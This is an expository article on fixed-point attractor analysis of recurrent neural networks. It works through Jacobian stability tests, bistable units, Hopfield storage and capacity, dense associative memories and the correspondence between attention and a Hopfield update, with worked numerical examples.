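# Fixed-point attractor analysis of recurrent neural networks: how to find what a network stores and how it retrieves it

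## Recurrent networks, fixed points and attractors

A recurrent neural network consists of simple computing units that feed back on one another, so its next state depends on its present state as well as its input. This feedback makes memory possible because the connections can sustain a pattern of activity after the input that produced it has stopped. Neuroscientists use these networks to model brain circuits, and engineers have trained them on speech, music and video.

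Fixed-point attractor analysis is a method for finding these self-sustaining patterns, which are the network's stored memories, and for explaining how an input brings the network into one of them. It starts from the connection weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit drives the others.

A memory in a recurrent network usually depends on many connections at once, so reading the weights one by one does not help much. Fixed-point analysis instead treats the network as a dynamical system, meaning a point that moves through a space according to a rule. The point is the network's *state*, the list of all its unit activities at one moment. With 1,000 units, the state is a list of 1,000 numbers, or one point in a space with 1,000 axes. The weights and the input determine where the state goes next from each point, and how fast. In the simplest case, a memory is a point where the state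 stops and to which it returns after a small disturbance.

### The two standard equations

Much of the literature writes the network in continuous time:

dx/dt = −x + Jφ(x) + Bu

Here x is the state, a list of the activities of the N units, and dx/dt is its rate of change, or velocity. The function φ acts on each unit separately and turns its activity into the signal it sends to the others. A common choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero with a slope of 1. The N × N matrix J holds the connections, and its entry Jᵢⱼ is how strongly unit j drives unit i. The list u holds the inputs, and the matrix B sets how strongly each input drives each unit. The term −x is a leak, which makes a unit's activity decay exponentially if nothing drives it. Sussillo and Barak use this form in *Opening the Black Box*, which proposed a way to find the fixed points of trained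 networks.

Networks in machine learning usually move in steps:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u)

The state, now written h, is again a list of N numbers, u is the input at that step, and F is one complete update, including the weights. F can be a single layer of tanh units or a much more complex update, such as that of a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, whose gates control what its units keep. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) uses this form.

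Continuous-time and discrete-time networks are closely related. Repeatedly computing the velocity from the continuous equation and moving the state at that velocity for a short time c is itself a discrete-time network.

### Fixed points and their stability

When the input u is constant, a *fixed point* is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged. In continuous time, the velocity is zero at a fixed point a, so a = Jφ(a) + Bu. In discrete time, a = F(a, u). Different constant inputs generally give different fixed points. For memory, the case u = 0 often matters most, because a memory has to outlast the input that started it.

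A fixed point must also be stable to store a memory. A pencil balanced on its tip is at a fixed point, but a small disturbance makes it fall. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, to which the network returns after small disturbances. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point, but a cycle of activity that repeats forever can also be an attractor. The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of starting states from which the network ends up there. The network retrieves a memory by starting in the right basin and running until it reaches the attractor.

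A *saddle* is a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. Sussillo and Barak highlight saddles with a single repelling direction because such a saddle can draw in states from a large volume of the space and then send them to two different attractors, depending on the side on which they leave. The states that flow exactly into the saddle belong to neither attractor's basin and form the boundary between the two basins, called the *separatrix*.

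To tell which kind of fixed point one has, displace the state from a by a small amount ε and follow ε. The velocity at a itself is zero, so the leading term in a Taylor expansion is the linear one:

dε/dt ≈ Mε

The matrix M is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the dynamics at that state. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is the change in the velocity of unit i per small change in the activity of unit j. For the continuous network, Mᵢⱼ equals Jᵢⱼφ′(aⱼ), minus 1 when i = j, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The slopes vary from state to state, so the same weights J can produce an attractor at one state and a saddle at another.

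*Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* (Pollock, 2020), a tutorial for newcomers, explains the next step in detail. A matrix like M typically has directions, called eigenvectors, along which it only rescales a displacement. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ. Along an eigenvector, the displacement changes in proportion to exp(λt), so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. Complex eigenvalues add rotation, and the sign of their real part determines whether the displacement spirals inward or outward. In continuous time, a fixed point is therefore stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a negative real part. It is a saddle if some real parts are negative and others positive, and it repels in every direction if all are positive.

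In discrete time the Jacobian contains the derivatives of F, and every step multiplies the displacement by λ. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a modulus (its size, regardless of sign or rotation) below 1. This test is easy to confuse with the one for continuous time, and the two can give different results. The one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)) has its only fixed point at 0, where the derivative is −2, so a small displacement doubles and changes sign at each step until the state alternates permanently between about +0.96 and −0.96. The continuous network with the same self-connection, dx/dt = −x − 2 tanh(x), has the eigenvalue −3 at 0 and settles there. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) names the two ways a real eigenvalue can leave the stable range in discrete time. A fold bifurcation occurs at +1, where fixed points typically appear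 or vanish in pairs, and a flip bifurcation occurs at −1, where this kind of alternation begins.

Fixed points are a good place to begin because the nonlinear dynamics close to a fixed point are qualitatively the same as the linear dynamics of the Jacobian, which are easy to solve. This result, the Hartman–Grobman theorem, requires that the Jacobian have no marginal eigenvalues, meaning eigenvalues with a real part of 0 in continuous time or a modulus of 1 in discrete time.

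For discrete time, the lecture note *Hartman-Grobman Theorem* also requires the Jacobian to be invertible. Smith and colleagues cite the theorem as theoretical support for analysing trained networks through their fixed points, and say that marginal cases do not seem to have caused major trouble in practice. The theorem guarantees that the linear picture holds in some neighbourhood, but does not give its size.

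### One unit that stores one bit

The smallest example has a single unit that drives itself with strength 2 and receives no input:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x)

Its fixed points solve x = 2 tanh(x). Zero is one of them. We can find another by starting from a guess of 2 and repeatedly applying 2 tanh(x), which gives 1.928, then 1.917, and settles at about 1.915. By symmetry, −1.915 is also a fixed point, and there are no others.

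With one unit, the Jacobian is a single number, the slope of the right-hand side, which is −1 + 2(1 − tanh²(x)). At 0 the slope is +1, so 0 is unstable. At ±1.915, tanh²(x) is about 0.917 and the slope is about −0.83, so both points are attractors. The textbook chapter *One-Dimensional Systems* explains that two stable fixed points on a line must have an unstable one between them, because the velocity has to change sign along the way.

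At x = 1 the state moves up at 0.52 per unit of time, and at x = 3 it moves down at about 1.01. Every positive start ends at +1.915 and every negative start at −1.915, so the separatrix is the single point 0. The network stores one bit, the sign of its starting state. It does not store the size, because starts at 0.3 and at 3 both approach +1.915 and soon become practically indistinguishable. To flip the bit, a disturbance has to carry the state from one attractor past 0. Small displacements from an attractor halve about every 0.8 units of time.

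In this example, the linear approximation is accurate near 0 but gets worse farther away. It predicts a velocity equal to x. At x = 0.1 the true velocity is 0.099, which is close to the prediction, but at x = 1 the prediction is almost twice the true value.

The unit has a memory only if it drives itself strongly enough. Stern, Sompolinsky and Abbott (2014), in *Dynamics of Random Neural Networks with Bistable Units*, treat the general equation dx/dt = −x + s tanh(x), where s is the strength of this self-drive. For s below 1, the only fixed point is 0, and it is stable. For s above 1, 0 is unstable and there are two attractors of opposite sign. At s = 1 exactly, the slope of dx/dt at 0 is 0, a marginal case that the Hartman–Grobman theorem excludes. A displaced state then returns to 0 slowly, and a displacement of 0.1 takes roughly 450 units of time to halve. The linear approximation predicts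 that the state stays where it is, because it drops the cubic term that causes the return.

De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizable memory recurrent units*, simulated a rescaled version of this unit in discrete time, with steps of c = 0.01. With a self-connection of −0.5, the state decayed to 0 from every starting value. With a self-connection of 2.5, positive starting values led to a state near +1 and negative ones to a state near −1. Their equation gives an eigenvalue at 0 of 0.985 in the first case and 1.015 in the second, so a small deviation from 0 shrinks or grows by about 1.5% per step, and over many steps the state either returns to 0 or moves away from it.

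De Geeter and colleagues use the contrast to argue against relying on state-space models alone. These sequence models, which now rival the Transformer, have strictly linear recurrent dynamics. De Geeter and colleagues say that such a model has one stable state, so whatever it holds must fade. If a linear network with constant input leaves two different states unchanged, it also leaves every state on the line through them unchanged. It can therefore have one isolated fixed point or, if an eigenvalue is exactly marginal, a continuum of them, but it can never have two separate attractors, so storing one of several distinct items requires a nonlinear φ.

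### More than one unit

Saddles need at least two dimensions. Put two copies of the unit with self-connection 2 side by side and leave them unconnected. Each coordinate of a fixed point can be −1.915, 0 or +1.915, which makes nine fixed points:

- Four have no zero coordinate, such as (1.915, −1.915). Both eigenvalues are −0.83, so these are attractors, and together they store two bits.
- Four have one zero, such as (1.915, 0). The eigenvalues are −0.83 and +1, so these are saddles.
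- At (0, 0) both eigenvalues are +1, and the point repels in every direction.

The saddle at (1.915, 0) lies between the attractors (1.915, 1.915) and (1.915, −1.915). States with a positive first coordinate and a second coordinate of exactly 0 flow into the saddle and form the separatrix between the two basins. A small push up or down from this line sets the second bit without changing the first. A network of N such unconnected units has 2ᴺ attractors, as Stern and colleagues note.

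Stern and colleagues added random connections of overall strength g between units with self-connection s. In a large network, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the state where all activity is zero then fill a disc of radius g centred on s − 1, so this state is stable only if s + g is below 1. In line with this, activity in their simulations of 400 units died out when s = 0.4 and g = 0.4, but fluctuated irregularly and never settled when s = 0.5 and g = 1.5. With stronger self-connections, the network again had a very large number of stable fixed points, but it wandered chaotically before reaching one, for a time that grew exponentially with N. Even a correct list of attractors can therefore be of little help in predicting what a network does in the time available.

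### Designing fixed points and discovering them

A training algorithm specifies what a recurrent network should output but not how the network should produce it, which is why, as Sussillo and Barak observe, people came to treat trained networks as black boxes. Training also doesn't show how many fixed points the network has or whether it uses them. An analyst has to search for them numerically, using the trained weights, and then check that they matter for the task.

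A designer can instead choose the states first and compute weights that make them fixed points. Pollock demonstrates a general method for doing this. At a chosen state the slopes φ′ are known, so the Jacobian depends linearly on the weights J. One can therefore prescribe eigenvalues and eigenvectors at a set of states and solve a linear equation for J. The advantage is that the designer knows how the finished network works, whereas a trained network has to be analyzed to find this out.

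*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) follows an 81-neuron network while a learning rule changes its weights, and traces the bifurcations through which the network forms memories. The network is a continuous-time version of Hopfield's associative memory, a classic design in which a short formula computes the weights directly from the patterns to be stored.

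## How a Hopfield network stores patterns as fixed points

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked how a network could recover a whole item from part of it, such as a full journal reference from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)". He noted that any physical system that flows towards locally stable states can do this, because a starting point near a stable state represents partial knowledge of that state.

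### The model and its energy

The network has N units with two possible values each. Hopfield used 0 and 1, but the algebra is simpler with −1 and +1, which most later work uses. Unit i adds up what it receives from the others,

zᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ

and takes the value +1 if zᵢ is positive and −1 if it is negative. If zᵢ is exactly 0, the unit keeps its value. The units update one at a time, in random order. Hopfield preferred this asynchronous scheme because he saw no evidence that neurons in the brain all act in step.

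To store P patterns, write ξₘᵢ for the value of unit i in pattern m and set

Jᵢⱼ = Σₘ ξₘᵢξₘⱼ, with Jᵢᵢ = 0

Each pattern adds 1 to the connection between two units if they have the same value in that pattern, and subtracts 1 if their values differ. Many papers also divide the connections by N, which doesn't change the sign of any unit's input and therefore doesn't change any updates.

The units switch abruptly, so there is no Jacobian with which to test stability. Hopfield used an energy function instead:

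E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The energy is low when units with a positive connection agree and units with a negative connection disagree. Suppose that unit k updates. The only terms that can change are those containing xₖ, namely −½ Σⱼ Jₖⱼxₖxⱼ and −½ Σⱼ Jⱼₖxⱼxₖ. The weights are symmetric (Jₖⱼ = Jⱼₖ), so the two sums are equal and together make −xₖzₖ. The input zₖ does not depend on xₖ, because the unit has no connection to itself. The energy therefore changes by

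ΔE = −Δxₖ zₖ

If the unit flips, its new value has the sign of zₖ, so Δxₖ is +2 or −2 with that same sign and the energy falls by 2|zₖ|. If it does not flip, the energy stays the same. Every flip strictly lowers the energy, so the network never returns to a state it has left. Since there are only 2ᴺ states, the flipping must stop. It stops at a state where no unit's input would flip it, which is a fixed point.

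The proof depends on both the symmetry and the one-at-a-time updates. If J₁₂ = 1 and J₂₁ = −1, unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite value of unit 1, so the pair cycles forever when the units update in turn. With J₁₂ = J₂₁ = 1 the weights are symmetric, but two units that start at (+1, −1) and update simultaneously swap values at every step.

In practice, a network can still settle into stable states when its weights are quite asymmetric. Hopfield simulated 30 units with random asymmetric weights and found that they mostly settled into a stable state, but occasionally entered a short cycle or wandered irregularly within a small region. When he stored patterns using connections in only one direction between each pair of units, errors became more frequent but the stable states remained.

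### Two patterns in six units

The patterns A = (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1) and B = (+1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1) agree at units 1, 3, 4 and 6 and disagree at units 2 and 5. In both patterns, units 1 and 3 have equal values, so J₁₃ = 2, and units 1 and 4 have opposite values, so J₁₄ = −2. Units 1 and 2 have equal values in A and opposite values in B, so the contributions cancel and J₁₂ = 0. The same calculation for the remaining pairs gives J₂₅ = −2 and no connection between units 2 and 5 and the other four.

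Now put the network in state A, compute each unit's input, and do the same for B:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Input in state A | +6 | +2 | +6 | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| Pattern B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Input in state B | +6 | −2 | +6 | −6 | +2 | −6 |

In both patterns, each unit's input has the same sign as its current value, so both patterns are fixed points. Each has energy −14. Flipping unit 1 in state A raises the energy to −2, but the unit's input is still +6. Its next update therefore restores A and lowers the energy by 2 × 6 = 12.

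Flipping unit 2 of A gives a state that differs from B only at unit 5. The network returns to A if unit 2 updates first and goes to B if unit 5 updates first.

### Signal and crosstalk

Units 2 and 5 receive weaker inputs because the two patterns interfere there. For any set of patterns, put the network in pattern 1 and substitute the storage rule into the input of unit i. Pattern 1 itself contributes ξ₁ᵢξ₁ⱼξ₁ⱼ = ξ₁ᵢ for each of the N − 1 other units, so

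zᵢ = (N − 1)ξ₁ᵢ + Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is the sum of ξₘᵢξₘⱼξ₁ⱼ over all other patterns m and all other units j. The first term is the signal, which always supports the correct value, and Cᵢ is the crosstalk. In the six-unit network the signal has strength 5. Crosstalk adds 1 to it at the units where A and B agree and takes away 3 at units 2 and 5, which gives the 6 and the 2 in the table.

If the patterns are random, the crosstalk is a sum of (P − 1)(N − 1) terms that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) compares this sum to a random walk, whose typical distance from the origin is the square root of the number of steps. The signal therefore exceeds the typical crosstalk by a factor of about √(N/P), and a unit takes the wrong value only when the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than it. For large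 networks, the error rate per unit depends only on P/N.

Hopfield's 0/1 units do somewhat worse. About half the units are at 0 in any pattern and send nothing, so the signal drops to N/2, while the typical crosstalk drops only to √((P − 1)N/2). For N = 100 and P = 10, the signal is 50 and the typical crosstalk is about 21, which gives an error probability of 0.0091 per bit under the Gaussian distribution. The chance that all 100 bits of a memory are right is then about e^(−0.91), or 0.40, compared with 0.6 in the simulation.

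The gap probably arises because this estimate treats the bits as independent. All the units of a memory share the same accidental resemblances to the other nine memories, so errors should cluster in the memories with the strongest resemblances and leave more of the others intact. Hopfield pointed out that −1/+1 units can store twice as many patterns with the same accuracy.

With 5 patterns stored in a network of 100 units, the memories were almost always stable. With 15, about half of them drifted to a stable state with fewer than 5 wrong bits, and the others ended up in quite different states. Hopfield concluded that errors become severe at around 0.15N patterns, where N is the number of units.

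### Spurious states

The storage rule makes the chosen patterns stable, but it also creates other stable states. Hopfield stored 5 random patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states. About 85% of the trials ended in a stored pattern, 10% in stable states with no obvious meaning, and 5% in stable states very close to a stored pattern.

His count of assigned memories included the reversed patterns, in which every unit has the opposite value. Reversing the whole state also reverses every input, so the reverse of a fixed point is also a fixed point. The 5 patterns therefore gave 10 target states. The network was 20 times as likely to reach some of them as others.

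Other spurious states are mixtures. A mixture of three random patterns gives each unit the value it has in at least two of them. It agrees with each pattern at about three quarters of the units, an overlap of ½. Ignoring crosstalk from other patterns, unit i receives about ½N(ξ₁ᵢ + ξ₂ᵢ + ξ₃ᵢ). The sign of this sum is the majority value, so the mixture is a fixed point. But where the patterns are split two to one, the input is only N/2, half of what a unit receives in a true memory, so crosstalk destabilizes mixtures more easily. Mixtures of an even number of patterns produce ties at some units, and Yampolskaya and Mehta accordingly name odd mixtures as the most common spurious attractors.

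Mixtures also have higher energy than stored patterns. Apart from a constant, E equals −½N² times the sum of the squared overlaps. A stored pattern contributes 1² = 1 to that sum, and a three-way mixture contributes 3 × ¼ = ¾. Moderate random noise in the updates can therefore remove the mixtures and leave the stored patterns. *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985) shows that, in networks that hold few patterns for their size, stored patterns are stable below a critical noise level and mixtures only below about 0.46 of that level.

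Similar patterns can also merge. Hopfield stored 8 patterns in 100 units and made two of them similar. When the two differed at 30 units, both were usually stable. When they differed at 20, there were usually two distinct stable states, displaced from the stored patterns. When they differed at 10, the two states had often merged into one.

### How many patterns fit

Published capacities differ by more than a factor of two, mostly because they define capacity differently. If a few wrong bits are acceptable, the limit is proportional to N. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, obtain about 0.14N by allowing at most 0.5% of the bits to be unstable when the network starts in a stored pattern. They call this threshold arbitrary, and a threshold of 1% would give about 0.18N.

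This estimate covers only the first updates. Each wrong unit changes the crosstalk at the others, so errors can then multiply. In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) calculated the final state with mean-field theory, which replaces the individual inputs with their statistics. They found that below about 0.14N patterns, usually quoted as 0.138N, the network has stable states that match the stored patterns almost perfectly. These states have the lowest energy only below 0.05N. Hopfield's figure of 0.15N is close, but it comes from small networks of 0/1 units and does not test the theory directly.

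Exact recall is a stricter demand. For a fixed ratio P/N, each bit has a fixed chance of being wrong, so a large enough network will always have some wrong bits. The chance per bit is roughly exp(−N/2P). To expect less than one error in the N bits of a pattern, P must stay below N/(2 ln N). To get every pattern exactly right, all NP bits have to be stable, which halves the limit again. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a Model of Associative Memory with Huge Storage Capacity*, list these constants side by side:

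| Requirement | Maximum number of patterns | For N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A few wrong bits allowed | 0.138N | 138 |
| A given pattern exactly stable | N/(2 ln N) | 72 |
| All patterns exactly stable | N/(4 ln N) | 36 |

These formulas describe large networks, so the last column is only a guide. A stable memory may still lack a useful basin of attraction, but Komlos and Paturi (1988) proved in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model* that memories do have one when the network stores fewer than N/(4 ln N) patterns.

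An overloaded network loses all its stored patterns. When Hopfield tried to store 500 patterns in 100 units, none was stable. He avoided this by restricting each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3, so that new patterns gradually overwrite old ones and the recent ones remain retrievable.

Changing the storage rule can also raise the limit. Yampolskaya and Mehta describe the projection rule, which corrects the weights for correlations between the patterns. According to Krotov and Hopfield, removing these correlations brings the capacity up to N patterns.

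### Graded units

Neurons and electronic amplifiers respond gradually, and critics doubted that the results would carry over to them. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons*, answered with a network that, in suitable units, follows the standard continuous-time equation:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ JᵢⱼVⱼ + uᵢ, where Vᵢ = φ(xᵢ)

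Here Vᵢ is the output of unit i, uᵢ is constant and φ is increasing. The energy gains a term for the leak and one for the input:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ JᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ + Σᵢ ∫₀^Vᵢ φ⁻¹(V) dV − Σᵢ uᵢVᵢ

Differentiate with respect to time, again using the symmetry of J. Each dVᵢ/dt appears multiplied by −(Σⱼ JᵢⱼVⱼ − xᵢ + uᵢ), and the bracket is just dxᵢ/dt. Since dVᵢ/dt = φ′(xᵢ) dxᵢ/dt,

dE/dt = −Σᵢ φ′(xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dt)²

The slope φ′ is positive, so the energy falls until every velocity is zero. A symmetric network of this kind cannot oscillate or become chaotic. The networks of Stern and colleagues can be chaotic because their random connections are not symmetric.

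The gain, which is the steepness of φ, determines how closely the stable states match those of the binary network. At very high gain, the two sets coincide. As the gain falls, the attractors move inward from the extreme values, then merge with saddles and disappear, until only the state with all outputs at zero remains.

Hopfield's example has two units that excite each other with strength 1, at a gain of 1.4. Solving its equations gives attractors at outputs of about (0.57, 0.57) and (−0.57, −0.57), compared with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) at infinite gain. Below a gain of 1, the network stores no patterns. The same weights can therefore store many patterns or none, depending on the units' gain.

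### A steeper energy

Krotov and Hopfield traced the low capacity to the shape of the energy, which falls too slowly as the state approaches a memory, so that many other memories still contribute comparable amounts. They replaced the square with a general function F:

E = −Σₘ F(ξₘ·x)

The dot product ξₘ·x is N times the overlap with pattern m. The model is the classical network, apart from constants, when F(y) = y², and a *dense associative memory* when F(y) = yⁿ with n above 2. Each unit still updates to whichever of its two values gives the lower energy.

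With a power n, each pattern pushes a unit towards its own value with a strength roughly proportional to (ξₘ·x)ⁿ⁻¹. If a network of 100 units is in one of its patterns, its dot product with that pattern is 100, and its dot product with an unrelated pattern is typically about 10 in size. For n = 2, the correct pattern therefore pushes ten times as hard as an unrelated one. For n = 3, the strengths are proportional to 10,000 and 100, so it pushes a hundred times as hard. Crosstalk grows only with the square root of the number of patterns, so the capacity grows with the square of this ratio. It is of order N for n = 2, N² for n = 3, and Nⁿ⁻¹ in general.

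Krotov and Hopfield's full formula for recall without errors also contains a factor that shrinks quickly with n. For N = 100, the formula gives about 11 patterns with n = 2 and about 360 with n = 3.

They also gave an example small enough to check by hand, in which three units store the four rows of the exclusive-or table. The third value in each row is +1 when the first two differ and −1 when they are equal. The dot products with the four rows are 3, −1, −1 and −1 for a stored state, and −3, 1, 1 and 1 for any other state. The squares add up to 12 in both cases, so the classical energy is the same for right and wrong answers. The cubes add up to 24 for a stored state and −24 for any other, so the network with n = 3 always completes the table correctly, even though it stores more patterns than it has units.

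A cubic energy, however, makes units interact in threes, which connections between pairs cannot do directly. Krotov and Hopfield later solved this by adding a layer of hidden units, but the network's capacity was at most proportional to the number of hidden units. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) presents a version with pairwise connections whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

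Demircigil and colleagues took the steepness further with F(y) = eʸ. They proved that this network can store exp(αN) random patterns as fixed points for any α below (ln 2)/2, which means almost 2^(N/2) patterns. (Yampolskaya and Mehta's table gives 2ᴺ, more than this proof supports.)

Storing more patterns reduces the network's tolerance for errors. If the network has to repair a fraction ρ of wrong bits after updating each unit once, the proof requires α to be below I(1 − 2ρ)/2, where I(y) = ½[(1 + y) ln(1 + y) + (1 − y) ln(1 − y)]. For N = 100, this allows about 10¹⁵ patterns with no errors to repair, 100 million with 10% wrong bits, and 700 with 25%. The theorem applies in the limit of large N, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) says the model has large basins of attraction, while other authors write that the basins vanish. These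 descriptions are compatible because the basins shrink to nothing at the maximum load but remain substantial at lower loads, even when the number of patterns is still exponential in N.

### One update as attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential model to states and patterns with continuous values. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the stored patterns. Their energy is, up to a constant,

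E = −(1/β) ln Σₘ exp(β ξₘ·x) + ½ x·x

where β controls the steepness. Setting its gradient to zero gives x = X softmax(βXᵀx), and they use the right-hand side as the update:

x(new) = X softmax(βXᵀx)

The update takes the dot product of the state with every pattern, uses a softmax to turn these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the patterns. Its fixed points are exactly the points where the gradient of the energy is zero.

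Attention, the central operation of the Transformer, compares a query vector with a set of key vectors and returns a weighted average of the associated value vectors. In matrix form, it is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. This equals one Hopfield update if the query is the state, the keys are the stored patterns, the values equal the keys, and β = 1/√d. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) and *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) both state this equivalence for a single attention head with identity matrices as projections.

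Ramsauer and colleagues add another matrix that converts the retrieved keys into values. An ordinary Transformer computes its values from the input with a separate matrix. The attention weights still match, but the output need not be a transformed average of keys. A Transformer layer also applies the operation once instead of iterating to a fixed point, and its keys come from the current input, so the "stored patterns" change with every text.

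One update can still come close to full retrieval. Suppose a network with d = 64 stores 11 mutually orthogonal patterns with entries of ±1, and the starting state has a dot product of 32 with the first pattern and 0 with the others. In the softmax, the first pattern's term is e^(32/√64) = e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and the other ten terms are each 1, so the first pattern receives a weight of 0.85. A second update raises this to 0.99, and the weight settles at about 0.997. It never reaches 1 because a softmax gives every pattern some weight. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* replaces the softmax with functions that can assign a weight of exactly zero, which makes exact retrieval possible.

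Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of storable patterns grows exponentially with the pattern dimension d. They count a pattern as stored if all states within a sphere around it converge to a single fixed point near it. With the constants from the cases they work out, the proof guarantees only about 7 patterns for d = 20 and 11 for d = 75.

When patterns are too similar, the fixed point is an average over a group of them or all of them. Ramsauer and colleagues found that in trained Transformers, heads in the first layers mostly averaged over all patterns, while heads in higher layers averaged over subsets. A typical head therefore may not retrieve a single stored item, even though its computation mathematically matches a Hopfield update.

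### All memories or none

All these models rely on an energy function, which most networks do not have. In *Dynamical stability for dense patterns in attractor neural networks*, Cohen and Lengyel (2025) studied graded units whose output can grow without limit. "Dense" here means that no unit is silent in any pattern, and is unrelated to dense associative memories. For a set of random patterns, they computed the smallest weights that make every pattern a fixed point. Such weights exist for up to N patterns but are generally not symmetric, so Cohen and Lengyel tested stability with the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each pattern.

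They found a critical number of patterns, proportional to N but smaller than N. Nearly all the patterns were stable below this number and unstable above it, though all remained fixed points. This happens because the right-hand edge of the bulk of the Jacobian's eigenvalues depends on the number of patterns and their shared statistics, and hardly at all on the individual pattern. As more patterns are stored, the edge moves to the right and crosses zero for all of them at nearly the same load.

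The stability of a stored pattern also depends on how the units respond to input. Suppose a unit's output is its input raised to the power q, with no threshold or noise. Scaling a stored pattern up by 1% then raises every input by 1% and every output by about q%. If q is above 1, this deviation grows, and the Jacobian has a positive eigenvalue, q − 1, in this direction. If q is well below 1, the response is very steep near zero, and disturbances that change the direction of the pattern grow instead. In simulations of 128 units, the network could store a substantial number of stable memories only when q was close to 1.

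Cohen and Lengyel conclude that below the critical load, a designer only needs to make the patterns fixed points, because they will then be stable. Their stability test is local, so it does not measure the basins of attraction. They leave open whether a biologically plausible learning rule could find comparable weights.

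## Reducing the Hopfield network to one equation

The energy argument proves that a symmetric network settles, but it doesn't show how fast the network retrieves a memory or at what gain a memory first appears. If the network stores only a few patterns, we can derive both from a much smaller description, in which the variables are how much of each pattern the state contains rather than the activity of each unit.

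### From N equations to one

Take the continuous-time network without input,

dx/dt = −x + Jφ(x)

with φ = tanh, and build the connections with Hopfield's storage rule, scaled by a gain g:

J = (g/N) Σₚ ξₚξₚᵀ

We now index the patterns by p and use m for the overlap. The matrix ξₚξₚᵀ has the entry ξₚᵢξₚⱼ in row i and column j. We keep its diagonal so that the algebra is exact. We also assume that the patterns have entries of ±1 and are orthogonal, so the dot product of two different patterns is 0 and that of a pattern with itself is N.

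The input that the units receive from each other is then

Jφ(x) = g Σₚ mₚξₚ, where mₚ = (1/N) Σᵢ ξₚᵢφ(xᵢ)

The number mₚ is the overlap between the network's output and pattern p. In any state, the input from the connections is a weighted sum of the P stored patterns, so J has rank P.

Now start the network in a multiple of the first pattern, x = κξ₁, and substitute:

1. Since tanh is an odd function and ξ₁ᵢ is +1 or −1, the output of unit i is tanh(κξ₁ᵢ) = ξ₁ᵢ tanh κ.
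2. The overlap with pattern 1 is m₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ ξ₁ᵢ² tanh κ = tanh κ.
3. The overlap with any other pattern is tanh κ times ξₚ·ξ₁/N, which is 0.
4. The network equation becomes ξ₁ dκ/dt = −κξ₁ + g tanh(κ)ξ₁.

Each unit's equation is the same equation multiplied by its own ξ₁ᵢ, so a single one remains:

dκ/dt = −κ + g tanh κ

This is the equation for the single unit that drives itself, with the gain g in place of the self-connection s. A network of a million units retrieving one pattern therefore behaves exactly like one unit storing one bit. The network's two attractors are the pattern and its reverse.

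The network therefore has a memory only if g is above 1, the same condition as for the single unit. Mathematicians call the change at g = 1, where two attractors split off from κ = 0 on either side, a *pitchfork bifurcation* after the shape of the diagram. The memory starts from nothing but strengthens quickly. Just above the bifurcation, tanh κ ≈ κ − κ³/3 gives κ ≈ √(3(g − 1)/g), so the growth is steepest at the beginning. Solving κ = g tanh κ numerically gives:

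| Gain g | κ at the memory | Overlap tanh κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.915 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2.98 | 0.995 |

Here, an overlap of 0.96 means that every unit has the correct sign but an output of magnitude 0.96 instead of 1, not that some units are wrong.

### Everything outside the patterns decays

A real cue is never an exact multiple of a pattern. Write the state as x = Σₚ κₚξₚ + r, where r is the part orthogonal to all the stored patterns. The connections contribute nothing in the direction of r, so only the leak acts on it:

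dr/dt = −r

This holds for r of any size, and r shrinks to less than 1% of its starting value within 5 units of time. After that, the state is practically a combination of the P patterns, so P numbers describe it.

The component r can interfere with retrieval until it decays. Suppose the network stores one pattern at g = 2 and starts at κ = 0.5, with r equal to 2 times the pattern at half the units and −2 times the pattern at the other half. The average output in the direction of the pattern is then ½(tanh 2.5 + tanh(−1.5)) = 0.04, compared with tanh 0.5 = 0.46 when r = 0. The initial velocity of κ is therefore −0.42 instead of +0.42, and the memory fades at first. But κ stays positive and climbs to 1.915 once r has decayed.

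With equal gains, any memory that exists is stable in every direction. All units have the same slope at the memory, 1 − tanh²κ, so the Jacobian's eigenvalue is −1 + g(1 − tanh²κ) along each stored pattern and −1 along all other directions. At g = 2, these eigenvalues are −0.83 and −1.

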